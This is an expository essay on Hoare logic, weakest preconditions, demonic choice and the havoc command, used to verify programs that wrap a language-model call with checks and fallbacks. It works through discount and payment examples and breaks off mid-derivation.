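# Demonic Choice, Havoc and Weakest Preconditions as Semantics for an Uncontrolled Program Component

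## Programs, assertions and choices made elsewhere

Predicate-transformer semantics gives programs a mathematical meaning, so that people can prove what a program does. Edsger Dijkstra introduced it in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975). For each command in a programming language, it supplies a rule that turns a condition wanted after the command into the condition needed before it. The refinement calculus extends the method so that one can also compare programs with specifications and with each other. Back and von Wright give a systematic account of this calculus in *Refinement Calculus* (1997).

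The method matters most where a program depends on something outside itself. Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) starts from the claim that one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. This claim is harder to apply to a program that reads a sensor or queries a language model, because the text does not contain the answer the program will receive. A proof can still use the text, which determines what the program will do with each answer it might get.

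### States, predicates and triples

A program's state is the value of each of its variables at one moment. If a program has two integer variables, then x = 3, y = 5 is one state and x = 3, y = 6 is another. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, equivalently define a state as a function from variables to values. A command changes the state. For example, x := x + y changes the first state to x = 8, y = 5. Each command in a sequence starts from the state the previous one produced, so a whole program, provided it finishes, can be treated as a single change from an initial state to a final one.

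A predicate is a condition on states, such as x > 0, or equivalently the set of all states in which that condition holds. "P and Q" is the overlap of the sets P and Q, and P implies Q exactly when P lies inside Q. The predicate true contains every state, and false contains none.

A Hoare triple, written {P} S {Q} in today's notation, joins a program S to two predicates, a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The triple holds if every terminating run of S that starts in a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying Q. For example, {x > 4} x := x + 1 {x > 5} holds, but {x > 3} x := x + 1 {x > 5} does not, because x might start at 4 and end at 5.

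The words "and finishes" carry more weight than they seem to. Hoare's own example was a program of two lines that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the non-negative integers:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do r := r − y; q := 1 + q od
```

The program DIV should divide x by y, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that x = r + y·q and r < y whenever DIV ends. The equation holds when the loop begins, because r is then x and q is 0. Each pass preserves it by subtracting y from r and adding one to q. The loop can stop only once r < y.

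But suppose y is 0. Then y ≤ r holds for ever, each pass subtracts nothing, and the program never stops. Hoare's triple survives this, because it concerns only the runs that finish. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness demands in addition that every run starting in P does finish, and for DIV that takes a stronger precondition:

```
partial:  {true}   DIV  {x = r + y·q and r < y}
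total:    {y > 0}  DIV  {x = r + y·q and r < y}
```

With y > 0 each pass lowers r by at least one, and r cannot fall below zero, so the passes run out.

Hoare conceded that his rules could not prove that a program terminates. Apart from proving the absence of infinite loops, he thought it was probably better to prove "conditional" correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning when a run hit a hardware limit. Dijkstra wanted correctness to include a guarantee of termination. A program that loops forever from every state is partially correct for every postcondition, even false. Software that waits for replies from elsewhere can fail in the same way, since an agent that hangs breaks no rule about its final state but never does its job.

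### Guarded commands and open choices

In the examples so far, each initial state leads to one final state at most. Dijkstra gave up that restriction. His building block, the guarded command, consists of a condition (the guard), an arrow, and the commands that may run if the guard holds. His smallest example, here with other variable names, finds the larger of two numbers a and b:

```
if a ≥ b → larger := a
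[] b ≥ a → larger := b
fi
```

The box separates the branches, and their order does not matter. If exactly one guard holds, its branch runs. If a = b, both guards hold and either branch may run; the program text does not determine which. If no guard holds, the program aborts, which counts as failure. Dijkstra's loop, written do … od, repeatedly selects a branch whose guard holds in the same way, until no guard holds.

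In this program the choice doesn't affect the result, since both branches store the same value when a = b. Another of Dijkstra's examples finds a k from 0 to n − 1 at which a function f is greatest. If f reaches its maximum at both 2 and 7, the program may finish with either value of k, and both are correct. Such a program maps an initial state to a set of possible final states. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (Mamouras, 2016) likewise defines the meaning of nondeterministic programs as functions from states to sets of states.

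Dijkstra admitted to "considerable mental resistance" before he could take nondeterministic programs seriously. On the hardware he was used to, if a program behaved differently on two runs, the machine was usually broken. A year later he called determinacy a rather dull special case, as Apt and Olderog recount in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (2023).

People use open choices for two different purposes. One is to leave freedom to the implementer, as Dijkstra did. According to Apt and Olderog, he wanted to postpone arbitrary decisions to the implementation and to restore a symmetry that the ordinary if-then-else lacks. A compiler may always try the first guard first, or whichever is faster. Someone with authority over the program makes the choice, possibly permanently, and could then delete the branch not chosen.

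The other purpose is to describe an environment outside the program's control. Mamouras's examples are thread scheduling, sensor readings and user input. Scheduling alone can change a program's result. Suppose x starts at 0 and two pieces of code run in parallel, one adding 1 to x twice and the other setting x to 2. Depending on whether the assignment runs after, between or before the two additions, x ends as 2, 3 or 4. The programmer cannot remove one of these outcomes by deleting a branch, and the choice may differ on every run. The idea is older than programming languages. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computability mentions "choice machines", which stop at an ambiguous point until an outside operator chooses for them.

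An environment of this kind may itself be deterministic. Back and von Wright trace the nondeterminism of computer systems largely to hidden information: a component may follow strict rules and still appear arbitrary from another component that has no access to its internal state. Mamouras gives an example in which an observer can tell only whether an integer x is negative, zero or positive. Adding 1 to a negative x then gives "negative or zero", although the addition is deterministic. A language model's reply can appear arbitrary from the calling program for much the same reason. It may depend on billions of internal numbers, some random draws and details of the hardware, none of which are among the program's variables.

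### Demonic, angelic and random choice

Whether a program with an open choice is correct depends on how one supposes the choice gets made. The smallest program that shows this sets x to 0 or 1:

```
if true → x := 0
[] true → x := 1
fi
```

Both guards always hold, so the possible final states are x = 0 and x = 1. Does the program achieve the postcondition x = 0?

A demonic choice is one the program does not control, so every outcome must be acceptable. If a program sets x to either 0 or 1, the postcondition "x = 0 or x = 1" succeeds, as does x² = x, but x = 0 fails because the other branch may run. In terms of sets, all possible final states must lie inside the postcondition. Peter Lauer's 1971 proof rule likewise proves a triple for "S₁ or S₂" by proving it for both S₁ and S₂. Dijkstra's guarded commands also treat choice this way, as do the tools that inherited his ideas. *SV-LIB 1.0*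 (2025), a standard format for exchanging problems between verification tools, requires the tools to consider every possible choice and therefore calls all choice in the format "demonic". The choice need not be malicious. Back and von Wright point out that the other party may simply have different priorities, though anyone who wants certainty must still prepare for the worst it could do.

The angelic reading makes the same choice in favour of the postcondition, so one acceptable outcome is enough. Now x = 0 and x = 1 each succeed as postconditions, but x = 2 fails because no branch leads there. Robert Floyd built a style of programming on this in 1967. His program for placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another picks each queen's row with a command that may return any number from 1 to 8, and fails if the new queen is under attack. Only the runs that avoid failure count,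 and they produce exactly the solutions. A real machine has to search for them, trying a row and backtracking when it fails. *Angelic Processes* (2015), a later study of this kind of choice, describes the break between the two traditions as Dijkstra's move away from Floyd's angelic choice points. Programs that mix angelic and demonic choice become games between opposing players.

A random choice follows known probabilities, so a useful postcondition has to state how likely a result is. If x := 0 runs with probability 1/3 and x := 1 with probability 2/3, then x = 0 holds at the end with probability 1/3. Apt and Olderog describe a proof system by Jerry den Hartog and Erik de Vink whose predicates can express the probability that an ordinary predicate holds. In a 1973 manuscript on loops, Dijkstra came close to a random reading when he postulated that the machine would select open branches in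 "fair random order". A day later he called this a mistake, because a proof that the loop stops would then depend on the fairness of the selection, which he found too tricky.

### The model call as a command

A model call, written y := model(p), queries a language model with the prompt p and stores the reply in the variable y. To reason about a program that contains this command, a prover needs a meaning for it. The least one can assume is that y holds some value of its declared type after the call. The command havoc y expresses exactly this assumption, since it terminates and gives y any value of its type, chosen demonically.

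Verification tools treated other outside inputs this way before anyone applied the idea to language models. The benchmarks of SV-COMP, a competition for program verifiers, include nondeterministic functions, which can return any value of a given type. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives user input and sensor readings as examples of what a benchmark might simulate. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does the same for an AI agent. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declares the model call as a method with no body. The verifier has no code to inspect, so it must allow for every value of the return type. That type, Action, lists the external effects that the surrounding software lets the agent request.

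The type chosen for the model's output determines how many of the possible bad outputs the proof has to cover. *SEVerA* (2026), a system that generates and verifies agent programs, declares its call to the model Claude as a function that takes a string and returns a string. The returned string may be empty, ungrammatical or irrelevant, and the program has to handle every case. With a type like Action, the proof starts only after other code has turned the model's text into an item on the list. Moon and Varshney trust, without proof, the small piece of code that supplies these typed actions.

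Of the three readings, the angelic one is wrong for a model call, since under it a program counts as correct if even one possible reply makes it work. The random reading fits better, because language models usually sample their words at random, but it needs probabilities that nobody has for every prompt the program might send, let alone for the next version of the model. The demonic reading needs no probabilities and still covers random models. Moon and Varshney argue this by fixing a realization of the random draws. In any given run, the model emits one particular sequence of actions, and the proof already covers every sequence. The demonic reading gives no figure, however, for how often the replies are good.

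Suppose, for example, that a shop lets a model propose a discount in per cent, and the owner will never grant more than 30. Let y be an integer:

```
y := model(p);
if 0 ≤ y ≤ 30 → d := y
[] y < 0 or y > 30 → d := 0
fi
```

The guards are a check, code that tests the returned value before the program uses it. The last branch is a fallback, ordinary code that supplies an acceptable value when the reply fails the check. The postcondition is 0 ≤ d ≤ 30. If y is in this range, d equals y; otherwise d is 0. The postcondition holds either way, so the program is correct for every integer the model could return. This argument uses no fact about the model or the prompt. Without the fallback, a reply of 45 would make no guard true, and the program would abort. Even with the fallback, a model that returns 30 for every customer passes the check, which would cost the shop money.

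On the demonic reading, the triple {P} y := model(p); S {Q}, where S is the code after the call, stands for a family of triples {P} y := v; S {Q}, one for each value v in the declared type T. The discount program needed two cases, but there are more than four billion if T is the 32-bit integers. If T is the strings of any length, there are infinitely many, and testing cannot cover them all. What does it mean in general to prove the surrounding program correct for every value in T, and how can a single proof do it?

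## Weakest preconditions under demonic choice

The discount program is correct for every reply because the code after the model call produces an acceptable d for any integer y. In a longer program this is harder to see by inspection, so one wants to calculate, from the code after the call, exactly which values of y lead to an acceptable result.

For a program S and a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) describes exactly the initial states from which S is certain to terminate in a state satisfying Q. It is called "weakest" because it admits all such states. Dijkstra's *The characterization of semantics* (1976) gives the example of a game that finds greatest common divisors on a piece of cardboard, with positions numbered up to 500 in each direction. No starting position leads to the answer 713, so the weakest precondition for that answer is false.

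The weakest liberal precondition wlp(S, Q), which does not require termination, describes the states from which S, if it terminates, ends in a state satisfying Q. The Hoare triple {P} S {Q} holds for partial correctness exactly when P implies wlp(S, Q), and for total correctness exactly when P implies wp(S, Q). Calculating either precondition once therefore determines every P for which the corresponding triple holds.

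Dijkstra defines the meaning of a command S as a rule that turns any postcondition Q into the precondition wp(S, Q), because a table listing wp(S, Q) for every Q would be unmanageably large. He calls such a rule a predicate transformer.

### Rules for programs without loops

The symbols ∧, ∨, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Assuming that every expression has a value, the rules are:

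| Command | wp(command, Q) | wlp(command, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| skip | Q | Q |
| abort | false | true |
| x := E | Q with E in place of x | Q with E in place of x |
| S; T | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) | wlp(S, wlp(T, Q)) |
| if B then S else T | (B ∧ wp(S, Q)) ∨ (¬B ∧ wp(T, Q)) | (B ∧ wlp(S, Q)) ∨ (¬B ∧ wlp(T, Q)) |
| if B → S [] C → T fi | (B ∨ C) ∧ (B ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (C ⇒ wp(T, Q)) | (B ⇒ wlp(S, Q)) ∧ (C ⇒ wlp(T, Q)) |

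The command skip does nothing, so Q must already hold. The command abort never reaches a final state, and Bonsangue and Kok define it as an endless loop in *Semantics, Orderings and Recursion in the Weakest Precondition Calculus*. Its wp is false because no initial state leads to a final state satisfying Q, while its wlp is true because abort never ends in a state that violates Q.

After x := E, x has the value that E had before. Q therefore holds afterwards exactly when Q with E in place of x holds beforehand. For x := x + 1 and the postcondition x > 5, this gives x + 1 > 5, or x > 4, the precondition in the first example of a Hoare triple above. For a sequence S; T, one works backwards through the program, first finding the states from which T establishes Q and then requiring S to end in one of them.

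Dijkstra's guarded if has three requirements under wp. At least one guard must hold, since the program otherwise aborts, and each branch whose guard holds must lead to Q. In the discount program the guards are 0 ≤ y ≤ 30 and its negation, and the postcondition is 0 ≤ d ≤ 30:

```
some guard holds:   0 ≤ y ≤ 30  ∨  ¬(0 ≤ y ≤ 30)    true
first branch:       0 ≤ y ≤ 30  ⇒  0 ≤ y ≤ 30       true
fallback:           ¬(0 ≤ y ≤ 30)  ⇒  0 ≤ 0 ≤ 30    true
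```

The weakest precondition is true, so the code after the call works for every integer y. Without the fallback, the first line and the weakest precondition both become 0 ≤ y ≤ 30. Under wlp, the precondition is still true without the fallback, because a run that aborts never reaches a final state with a bad d. A proof of partial correctness would therefore still hold if the fallback were deleted.

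### A calculation through three commands

Suppose the shop sells an item for 200 euros and adds five percentage points to the discount the model proposes, as a reward for loyal customers. One per cent of the price is 2 euros. The owner's limit of 30 per cent means that the final price must lie between 140 and 200. The conditions in braces below come from working upwards from the last line:

```
{ −5 ≤ y ≤ 25 }
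d := y + 5;
{ 0 ≤ d ≤ 30 }
cut := 2·d;
{ 0 ≤ cut ≤ 60 }
price := 200 − cut
{ 140 ≤ price ≤ 200 }
```

Replacing price with 200 − cut in the postcondition gives 140 ≤ 200 − cut ≤ 200, which simplifies to 0 ≤ cut ≤ 60. Replacing cut with 2·d then gives 0 ≤ d ≤ 30, and replacing d with y + 5 gives −5 ≤ y ≤ 25.

The old check, 0 ≤ y ≤ 30, is therefore no longer enough, because a reply of 28 would pass it and bring the price down to 134 euros. The weakest precondition is the loosest check that makes these three commands safe.

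Dijkstra used the same kind of calculation to find guards for his programs. To store the larger of a and b, he first tried larger := a. The result must equal a or b and be at least as large as both. Substituting a for larger reduces this requirement to a ≥ b, which became the first guard. The assignment larger := b gave the second guard, b ≥ a. At least one guard always holds, so the program could not abort and was complete.

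### Binary demonic choice

The command S ⊓ T runs either S or T, and the program does not control which. It has the same meaning as a guarded if with two branches whose guards are both true. The rule for the guarded if then reduces to

```
wp(S ⊓ T, Q)  =  wp(S, Q) ∧ wp(T, Q)
```

The rule can also be derived from the possible runs. Harrison (1998), in *Formalizing Dijkstra*, rebuilt the theory in the proof assistant HOL and gave each command a set of possible outcomes from each initial state. An outcome is either a final state or "loops". An initial state satisfies wlp(S, Q) when every final state in its set satisfies Q, and it satisfies wp(S, Q) when, in addition, the set does not contain "loops". The outcomes of S ⊓ T are those of S together with those of T, so they meet the conditions for wp exactly when the outcomes of S and the outcomes of T both do. The same argument gives the rule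 for wlp.

In the shop, suppose a reply can only be 20 or 28, and replace the model call with y := 20 ⊓ y := 28. The code after the choice requires −5 ≤ y ≤ 25. The first branch satisfies this and the second does not, so the weakest precondition of the whole program is true ∧ false, which is false. If the reply has an integer type, the conjunction has one part for each value of that type.

The word "demonic" suggests an opponent who knows the postcondition and picks a branch that breaks it, and Mamouras describes the choice as a move in a game by a demon who tries to falsify the specification. The demon can win exactly when at least one branch can fail, so the conjunction, which requires both branches to succeed, already expresses that the demon cannot win.

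The rule uses no probabilities, and *Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, a thesis chapter on the method, warns against giving each branch a probability of one half, since nothing is known about which will run. Dijkstra, Rem and colleagues (1982), in *From predicate transformers to predicates*, proved that wp depends only on which initial states guarantee that the command terminates and which final states it is then certain to avoid. wp(S, Q) holds exactly when S is certain to terminate and every final state it might reach satisfies Q.

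A theory that starts from a different kind of choice can also define demonic choice with a small change. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) builds programs out of sets. The precondition of its basic choice command is the union of the branches' preconditions, so the command accepts an initial state if either branch does. The demonic version uses the intersection instead.

### The healthiness conditions

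Dijkstra listed several laws that every wp obeys. Later authors call them healthiness conditions, because a predicate transformer that breaks one of them does not describe a program of Dijkstra's kind.

The law of the excluded miracle is wp(S, false) = false. It rules out commands that guarantee the postcondition false, which no state satisfies. Such a command would also guarantee every other postcondition, so if a model call had this property, any code placed after it would count as correct. Some later versions of the theory allow these commands and call them miracles. The law does not hold for wlp, since wlp(abort, false) is true. In general, wlp(S, false) describes the initial states from which S never terminates.

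Monotonicity means that if Q implies R, then wp(S, Q) implies wp(S, R). For example, a command that guarantees a discount of at most 25 per cent from some initial state also guarantees a discount of at most 30 per cent from that state.

Conjunctivity is the equation

```
wp(S, Q) ∧ wp(S, R)  =  wp(S, Q ∧ R)
```

If every run from a state ends in Q and every run from it ends in R, then every run from it ends in Q ∧ R. The converse follows from monotonicity, since Q ∧ R implies both Q and R. One person can therefore prove 0 ≤ d and another d ≤ 30, and the two proofs together establish the postcondition 0 ≤ d ≤ 30.

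Conjunctivity rules out angelic choice. An angelic choice between x := 0 and x := 1 can achieve x = 0 and can achieve x = 1, but cannot achieve both at once. *Bunch theory* (2019) notes that languages with both angelic and demonic choice lose conjunctivity but keep monotonicity. Monotonicity is the more basic law and follows from conjunctivity. If Q implies R, then Q ∧ R equals Q, so wp(S, Q) equals wp(S, Q) ∧ wp(S, R) and therefore implies wp(S, R).

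### Why "or" behaves differently

One might expect a similar equation for "or". The program x := 0 ⊓ x := 1 shows that it fails:

```
wp(x := 0 ⊓ x := 1,  x = 0)           =  (0 = 0) ∧ (1 = 0)  =  false
wp(x := 0 ⊓ x := 1,  x = 1)           =  (0 = 1) ∧ (1 = 1)  =  false
wp(x := 0 ⊓ x := 1,  x = 0 ∨ x = 1)   =  true ∧ true        =  true
```

The program guarantees neither x = 0 nor x = 1, but it does guarantee that one of them holds. In general, wp(S, Q) ∨ wp(S, R) implies wp(S, Q ∨ R), but the reverse can fail. The reverse holds for a deterministic program because it has only one possible run from each initial state. If that run ends in a state satisfying Q ∨ R, the program guarantees Q or guarantees R from that initial state. *Angelic Processes* notes that a theory in which wp(S, Q ∨ R) always equals wp(S, Q) ∨ wp(S, R) could not model demonic choice.

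Every integer reply from a model call is either within the owner's limits or outside them, so "within or outside" always holds after the call. Neither "within" nor "outside" is guaranteed on its own, so the code needs a branch for each case.

Dijkstra expected to have very little use for the full equation, although nondeterminism had once alarmed him. *The characterization of semantics* dates the alarm to around 1958, when he wrote basic software for a machine with interrupts, signals that let a device break into a running program at unpredictable moments. He delayed the decision to include interrupts by at least three months.

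### A choice between skip and abort

Some components either answer or hang. The simplest model of this is skip ⊓ abort, which either leaves the state unchanged or never finishes:

```
wp(skip ⊓ abort, Q)   =  Q ∧ false  =  false
wlp(skip ⊓ abort, Q)  =  Q ∧ true   =  Q
```

Suppose `x` is initially 5 and the postcondition is `x = 5`. The program is correct under wlp because the only final state it can reach is its initial state. It fails under wp for every postcondition, even `true`, because it might never finish.

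A list of a program's possible final states does not show whether the program might also run forever. Verscht and Kaminski (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Hoare-Like Logics*, point out that skip and a choice between skip and an endless loop have the same possible final states. Harrison's extra outcome, "loops", distinguishes them. If a program might run forever from some initial state, Bonsangue and Kok instead count every state, as well as non-termination, among its possible outcomes from there. The program then cannot guarantee any postcondition from that initial state, and they give this as the reason for the name "demonic choice".

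The same two authors state an equation that connects the two kinds of precondition:

```
wp(S, Q)  =  wp(S, true) ∧ wlp(S, Q)
```

Every state satisfies true, so wp(S, true) describes the initial states from which S is certain to terminate. One can therefore prove total correctness in two steps, first showing that any final state satisfies Q, ignoring termination, and then showing that S terminates, ignoring Q. For a program that calls a remote model, the second step might rely on a timeout that cuts off a slow call and runs the fallback.

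### When the precondition fails

If wp(S, Q) is false in some initial state, then at least one run of S from that state either ends in a state where Q is false or does not terminate. A deterministic program has only one run from that state, so it will fail, but a nondeterministic program may also have runs that succeed.

*Weakest Precondition Reasoning* gives an example program that begins by either setting y to 1 or lowering y by 1. The rest of the program succeeds exactly when y is positive. The first branch always succeeds, and the second succeeds only when y − 1 > 0, so the weakest precondition is y > 1. Starting from y = 0, the program still succeeds if the first branch runs, but that branch is not guaranteed to run.

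Verscht and Kaminski sort initial states by three questions: can the program end in Q, can it end outside Q, and can it fail to terminate? Something must happen on every run, so three "no" answers are impossible, which leaves seven classes:

| Can end in Q | Can end outside Q | Can fail to terminate | wp(S, Q) | wlp(S, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | true | true |
| yes | no | yes | false | true |
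| no | no | yes | false | true |
| yes | yes | no | false | false |
| no | yes | no | false | false |
| no | yes | yes | false | false |
| yes | yes | yes | false | false |

Only the first class satisfies wp. When wlp(S, Q) is false, the last four rows show that some run definitely ends outside Q.

A failed proof can show a programmer a specific reply that leads to a bad result. Suppose someone tries to prove the three-command price calculation correct with the old check, 0 ≤ y ≤ 30, as its precondition. The proof requires that 0 ≤ y ≤ 30 implies −5 ≤ y ≤ 25, which is false for y = 26. Running the code with y = 26 gives d = 31, cut = 62 and price = 138, two euros below the owner's limit. If the program contains a demonic choice, the part of the conjunction that fails identifies the branch to inspect.

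If a state falls outside the weakest precondition, something can go wrong, but this does not follow for a precondition that is merely sufficient. For example, the triple with precondition 0 ≤ y ≤ 10 holds for the price calculation, but the program also works when y = 20, which lies outside that precondition.

Verification tools automate the search for such values. They turn the program and its annotations into logical formulas, often by a weakest-precondition calculation, and pass them to a solver that looks for values that make a formula false. The values it finds can be hard to read. *Improving Counterexample Quality from Failed Program Verification* (2022) reports that a solver's output often runs to hundreds of lines and contains very large integers. The paper presents a tool, CEAM, that produces simpler counterexamples for programs in the language Eiffel.

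A counterexample from a tool also needs checking, because the fault may lie in the annotations rather than the program. Suppose a program calls a function that always returns 10, but its postcondition only requires the result to be positive. A proof that relies on this postcondition may fail for a return value of 50, which the function never returns. *Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking* (2021) distinguishes such cases from errors in the program by running the program twice. The first run executes the function's code. The second skips the call in one "giant step" and takes the result from the counterexample. If only the second run fails, the postcondition is too weak.

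Modelling a model call as one that may return any integer assumes nothing about the reply except its type. The counterexample y = 26 shows that the price calculation cannot handle that reply, but it is not evidence that any model would send it. The programmer can repair the code by changing the check to −5 ≤ y ≤ 25 without knowing how often such a reply would occur.

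## Havoc as a model of an arbitrary return value

The rule for S ⊓ T gives a conjunction of two conditions. If a model's reply can be any integer, the conjunction needs one condition for every integer. Nobody can write that out, but the symbol ∀, "for all", expresses it in one line:

```
wp(havoc y, Q)  =  ∀y. Q
```

wp(havoc y, Q) holds in a state if Q is true for every value of y's type, with all other variables unchanged. The rule for wlp is the same, because havoc y always terminates. A different command, havoc y ⊓ abort, models a call that might hang, and its wp is false for every postcondition.

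Four small cases show how the rule works when y and b are integers:

```
wp(havoc y, y = 5)           =  ∀y. y = 5     =  false
wp(havoc y, y² ≥ 0)          =  ∀y. y² ≥ 0    =  true
wp(havoc y, b ≥ 0)           =  ∀y. b ≥ 0     =  b ≥ 0
wp(havoc y; y := 3, y = 3)   =  ∀y. 3 = 3     =  true
```

The postcondition y = 5 fails even if y was 5 before the call. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2023), in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs*, describe havoc as forgetting the variable's current value. If the program overwrites the reply, as in the last line, the reply cannot make the postcondition fail.

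The line for b ≥ 0 depends on the assumption that the call to the component changes only y. If the model could use a tool that moves money during the call, the program would need havoc b as well, and nothing would then guarantee b ≥ 0.

Schröer and colleagues work with programs that toss coins, so their rules compute numbers instead of truth values. Their rule for havoc x takes the infimum of the numbers that the possible values of x would give, which is the smallest of them if there is a smallest. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the result is 1 exactly when the postcondition holds for every x, so the rule reduces to the one with ∀. *Countable Nondeterminism in Weighted Programming with an Application to Mechanized Foundations* (2026) has a rule of the same form, with one term for each natural number that x might become.

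*SV-LIB 1.0* distinguishes havoc, which leaves data open, from a choice that leaves open which branch runs. Either can express the other. Dijkstra's guarded if turns into havoc y if it has one branch y := v for every value v and all the guards are true. In the other direction, let c be a new variable that is either true or false:

```
wp(havoc c; if c then S else T, Q)  =  wp(S, Q) ∧ wp(T, Q)
```

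This is the rule for S ⊓ T. The type of y must contain at least one value, because over an empty type ∀y. false is true, and havoc y would violate the law of the excluded miracle.

### Early forms of the command

The idea is older than the name. Back (1980), in *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements*, introduced a command that gives variables new values, chosen so that some condition C becomes true. He called it an atomic description and compared it to a nondeterministic assignment. It can also add variables to the state or remove them. Leaving that aside, and writing Q for the postcondition, his rule for a variable x is

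```
(∃x. C)  ∧  (∀x. C ⇒ Q)
```

Some value must satisfy C (∃ means "there is"), and every value that satisfies C must also satisfy Q. If C is always true, the rule reduces to ∀x. Q, so havoc is the special case with no condition. One of Back's examples, taken from Dijkstra's 1976 book, sets x to "any non-negative integer".

The condition C may mention other variables. For example, the command for "any payment up to the current balance b" has 0 ≤ y ≤ b as its condition C. If b is 60, the command allows 61 values. If b is negative, it allows none, and Back treats it as nonterminating. Back wanted a single language for programs and their specifications, and a command with a condition can serve as either.

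Dijkstra and Scholten's *Predicate Calculus and Program Semantics* (1990) defines havoc before any other command, even skip and abort. Their havoc takes no argument and may change every variable in the program. It always terminates, but nothing else is known about its result, so it guarantees a postcondition only if that postcondition is true in every state. They recommend it for constructing counterexamples. The name may be a little older than the book, because the chapter began as a manuscript, *Semantics of straight-line programs*, number 910 in Dijkstra's series.

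The same chapter also includes the one-variable command, described as "assign to n an arbitrary natural number". Dijkstra and Scholten build it as a guarded if with infinitely many branches, n := 0, n := 1 and so on, with every guard true. Its rule requires the postcondition to hold whichever natural number replaces n. Today's havoc y has the same meaning as this command, though it shares its name with their first one.

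### A payment from an account

Suppose a company lets a language model propose payments from an account. Let b be the balance and y the proposed payment, both whole numbers of euros. The program subtracts the payment, and the balance must not fall below zero:

```
havoc y;
b := b − y
{ b ≥ 0 }
```

Working backwards, the assignment turns b ≥ 0 into b − y ≥ 0, or y ≤ b. Havoc then adds the quantifier:

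```
wp(b := b − y,  b ≥ 0)            =  y ≤ b
wp(havoc y; b := b − y,  b ≥ 0)   =  ∀y. y ≤ b  =  false
```

No integer is at least as large as all the others, so this program is unsafe from every opening balance, however large.

One fix is to restrict y's type to whole numbers from 0 to 100. The largest possible y is then 100, so the precondition becomes b ≥ 100. With a balance of 60, the proof fails even if the model has never returned a number above 20. The proof also assumes that the code correctly converts the model's text into such a number or rejects it.

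The other repair leaves y an arbitrary integer and adds a check, with skip as the fallback:

```
havoc y;
if y ≤ b then b := b − y else skip
{ b ≥ 0 }
```

If y ≤ b, the payment is safe. Otherwise skip leaves b alone, so b must already be at least 0:

```
wp(if … , b ≥ 0)             =  y ≤ b  ∨  (y > b ∧ b ≥ 0)
                             =  y ≤ b  ∨  b ≥ 0
wp(havoc y; if … , b ≥ 0)    =  ∀y. (y ≤ b  ∨  b ≥ 0)
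                             =  b ≥ 0
```

For the last step, if b ≥ 0, the condition in brackets holds for every y. If b is negative, the reply y = b + 1 makes both halves false. So the program never overdraws an account that starts at zero or above, which is the most one can ask of a program that must cope with every reply. An account that starts at −5, for example, stays at −5 if the model returns 10.

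### The weakest sufficient check

The check y ≤ b is the condition that the calculation had reached just before it got to havoc. The same method finds a check for any program of this form:

```
havoc y;
if C then S else F
{ Q }
```

C is the check, S the action and F the fallback. The program is correct from a given state if, for every y, C implies wp(S, Q) and the negation of C implies wp(F, Q). The check may therefore admit only replies for which wp(S, Q) holds, and the weakest such check is wp(S, Q). A stricter check, such as y ≤ b ∧ y ≤ 50, is also safe here but sends some harmless payments to the fallback. A looser check admits at least one reply that overdraws the account.

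But the check y ≤ b also accepts negative payments. A payment of −1000 passes, and subtracting it raises the balance by 1000 euros. The proof is still correct, because the postcondition b ≥ 0 sets no upper limit on the balance.

To rule this out, the postcondition has to compare the final balance with the initial one. Let b₀ be a variable that equals b at the start and that the program never changes, and require 0 ≤ b ≤ b₀ at the end:

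```
wp(b := b − y,  0 ≤ b ≤ b₀)   =  0 ≤ b − y ≤ b₀
and, since b = b₀ here,          0 ≤ y ≤ b
```

The calculation now gives the lower limit on y, so the programmer didn't have to think of negative payments when writing the check. Whoever wrote the postcondition still had to think of a growing balance. The proof establishes only what the postcondition states, and this postcondition is still rather weak. A program whose check rejects every payment satisfies it, because an account that never pays anyone neither grows nor goes overdrawn.

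A postcondition that mentions y can demand that the program carry out acceptable payments:

```
(0 ≤ y ≤ b₀  ⇒  b = b₀ − y)   ∧   (¬(0 ≤ y ≤ b₀)  ⇒  b = b₀)
```

The proof now fails if the check rejects a payment of 10 from an account holding 50. Starting from b = b₀ ≥ 0, the check must be equivalent to 0 ≤ y ≤ b, except that it may accept or reject y = 0, since paying nothing and doing nothing have the same effect.

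The program is still correct if the model returns y = b on its first call and empties the account. No condition on b and y alone can express that the company owed the money. To express that, the state would need to include the recipient and the unpaid invoices, and someone would have to specify what makes a payment legitimate.

### A choice that may depend on the whole state

Without a check, the payment program is unsafe for every balance b, because the reply can always be larger than b. For example, if b is a billion euros, a reply of a billion and one breaks the program. The formula ∀y. y ≤ b is evaluated in a state where b is already fixed, so the value of y that makes it false may depend on b and on every other variable in the state.

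Treating the reply as one unknown constant k, the same for all balances, would be a much stronger assumption. Any balance of at least k would then be safe, so even without knowing k, we could conclude that all large enough balances are safe. We can't conclude this under havoc.

The prompt p doesn't appear in the rule, so replacing y := model(p) with havoc y gives the same precondition whatever the prompt contains. Adding "never propose more than the balance" to the prompt may well make bad proposals rarer, but it doesn't change the proof, so the program still needs the check.

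Havoc allows the reply to depend on variables that were not in the model's input, which may be unrealistic. This hardly matters for the payment program, since a model could return an amount above the balance by chance. It matters more when a program's correctness depends on a value being hidden from the model, such as a password or the result of a coin toss, because havoc allows a reply that matches it.

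### A new choice at each call, or one unknown function

Another way to model an unknown component is to treat the language model as an uninterpreted function f from prompts to replies, which means assuming nothing about which function it is. A prover may use only one fact about f, that equal prompts give equal replies. Havoc doesn't provide this fact, because each havoc can return a different value, even for the same prompt.

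The difference shows up as soon as a program calls the model twice. The following program checks one reply, then sends the same prompt again and pays out the new reply:

```
y := model(p);
if 0 ≤ y ≤ b then
    z := model(p);
    b := b − z
else skip
{ 0 ≤ b ≤ b₀ }
```

Assume that b = b₀ ≥ 0 at the start. The fallback is then safe, and the payment is safe exactly when 0 ≤ z ≤ b. What remains to prove is:

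```
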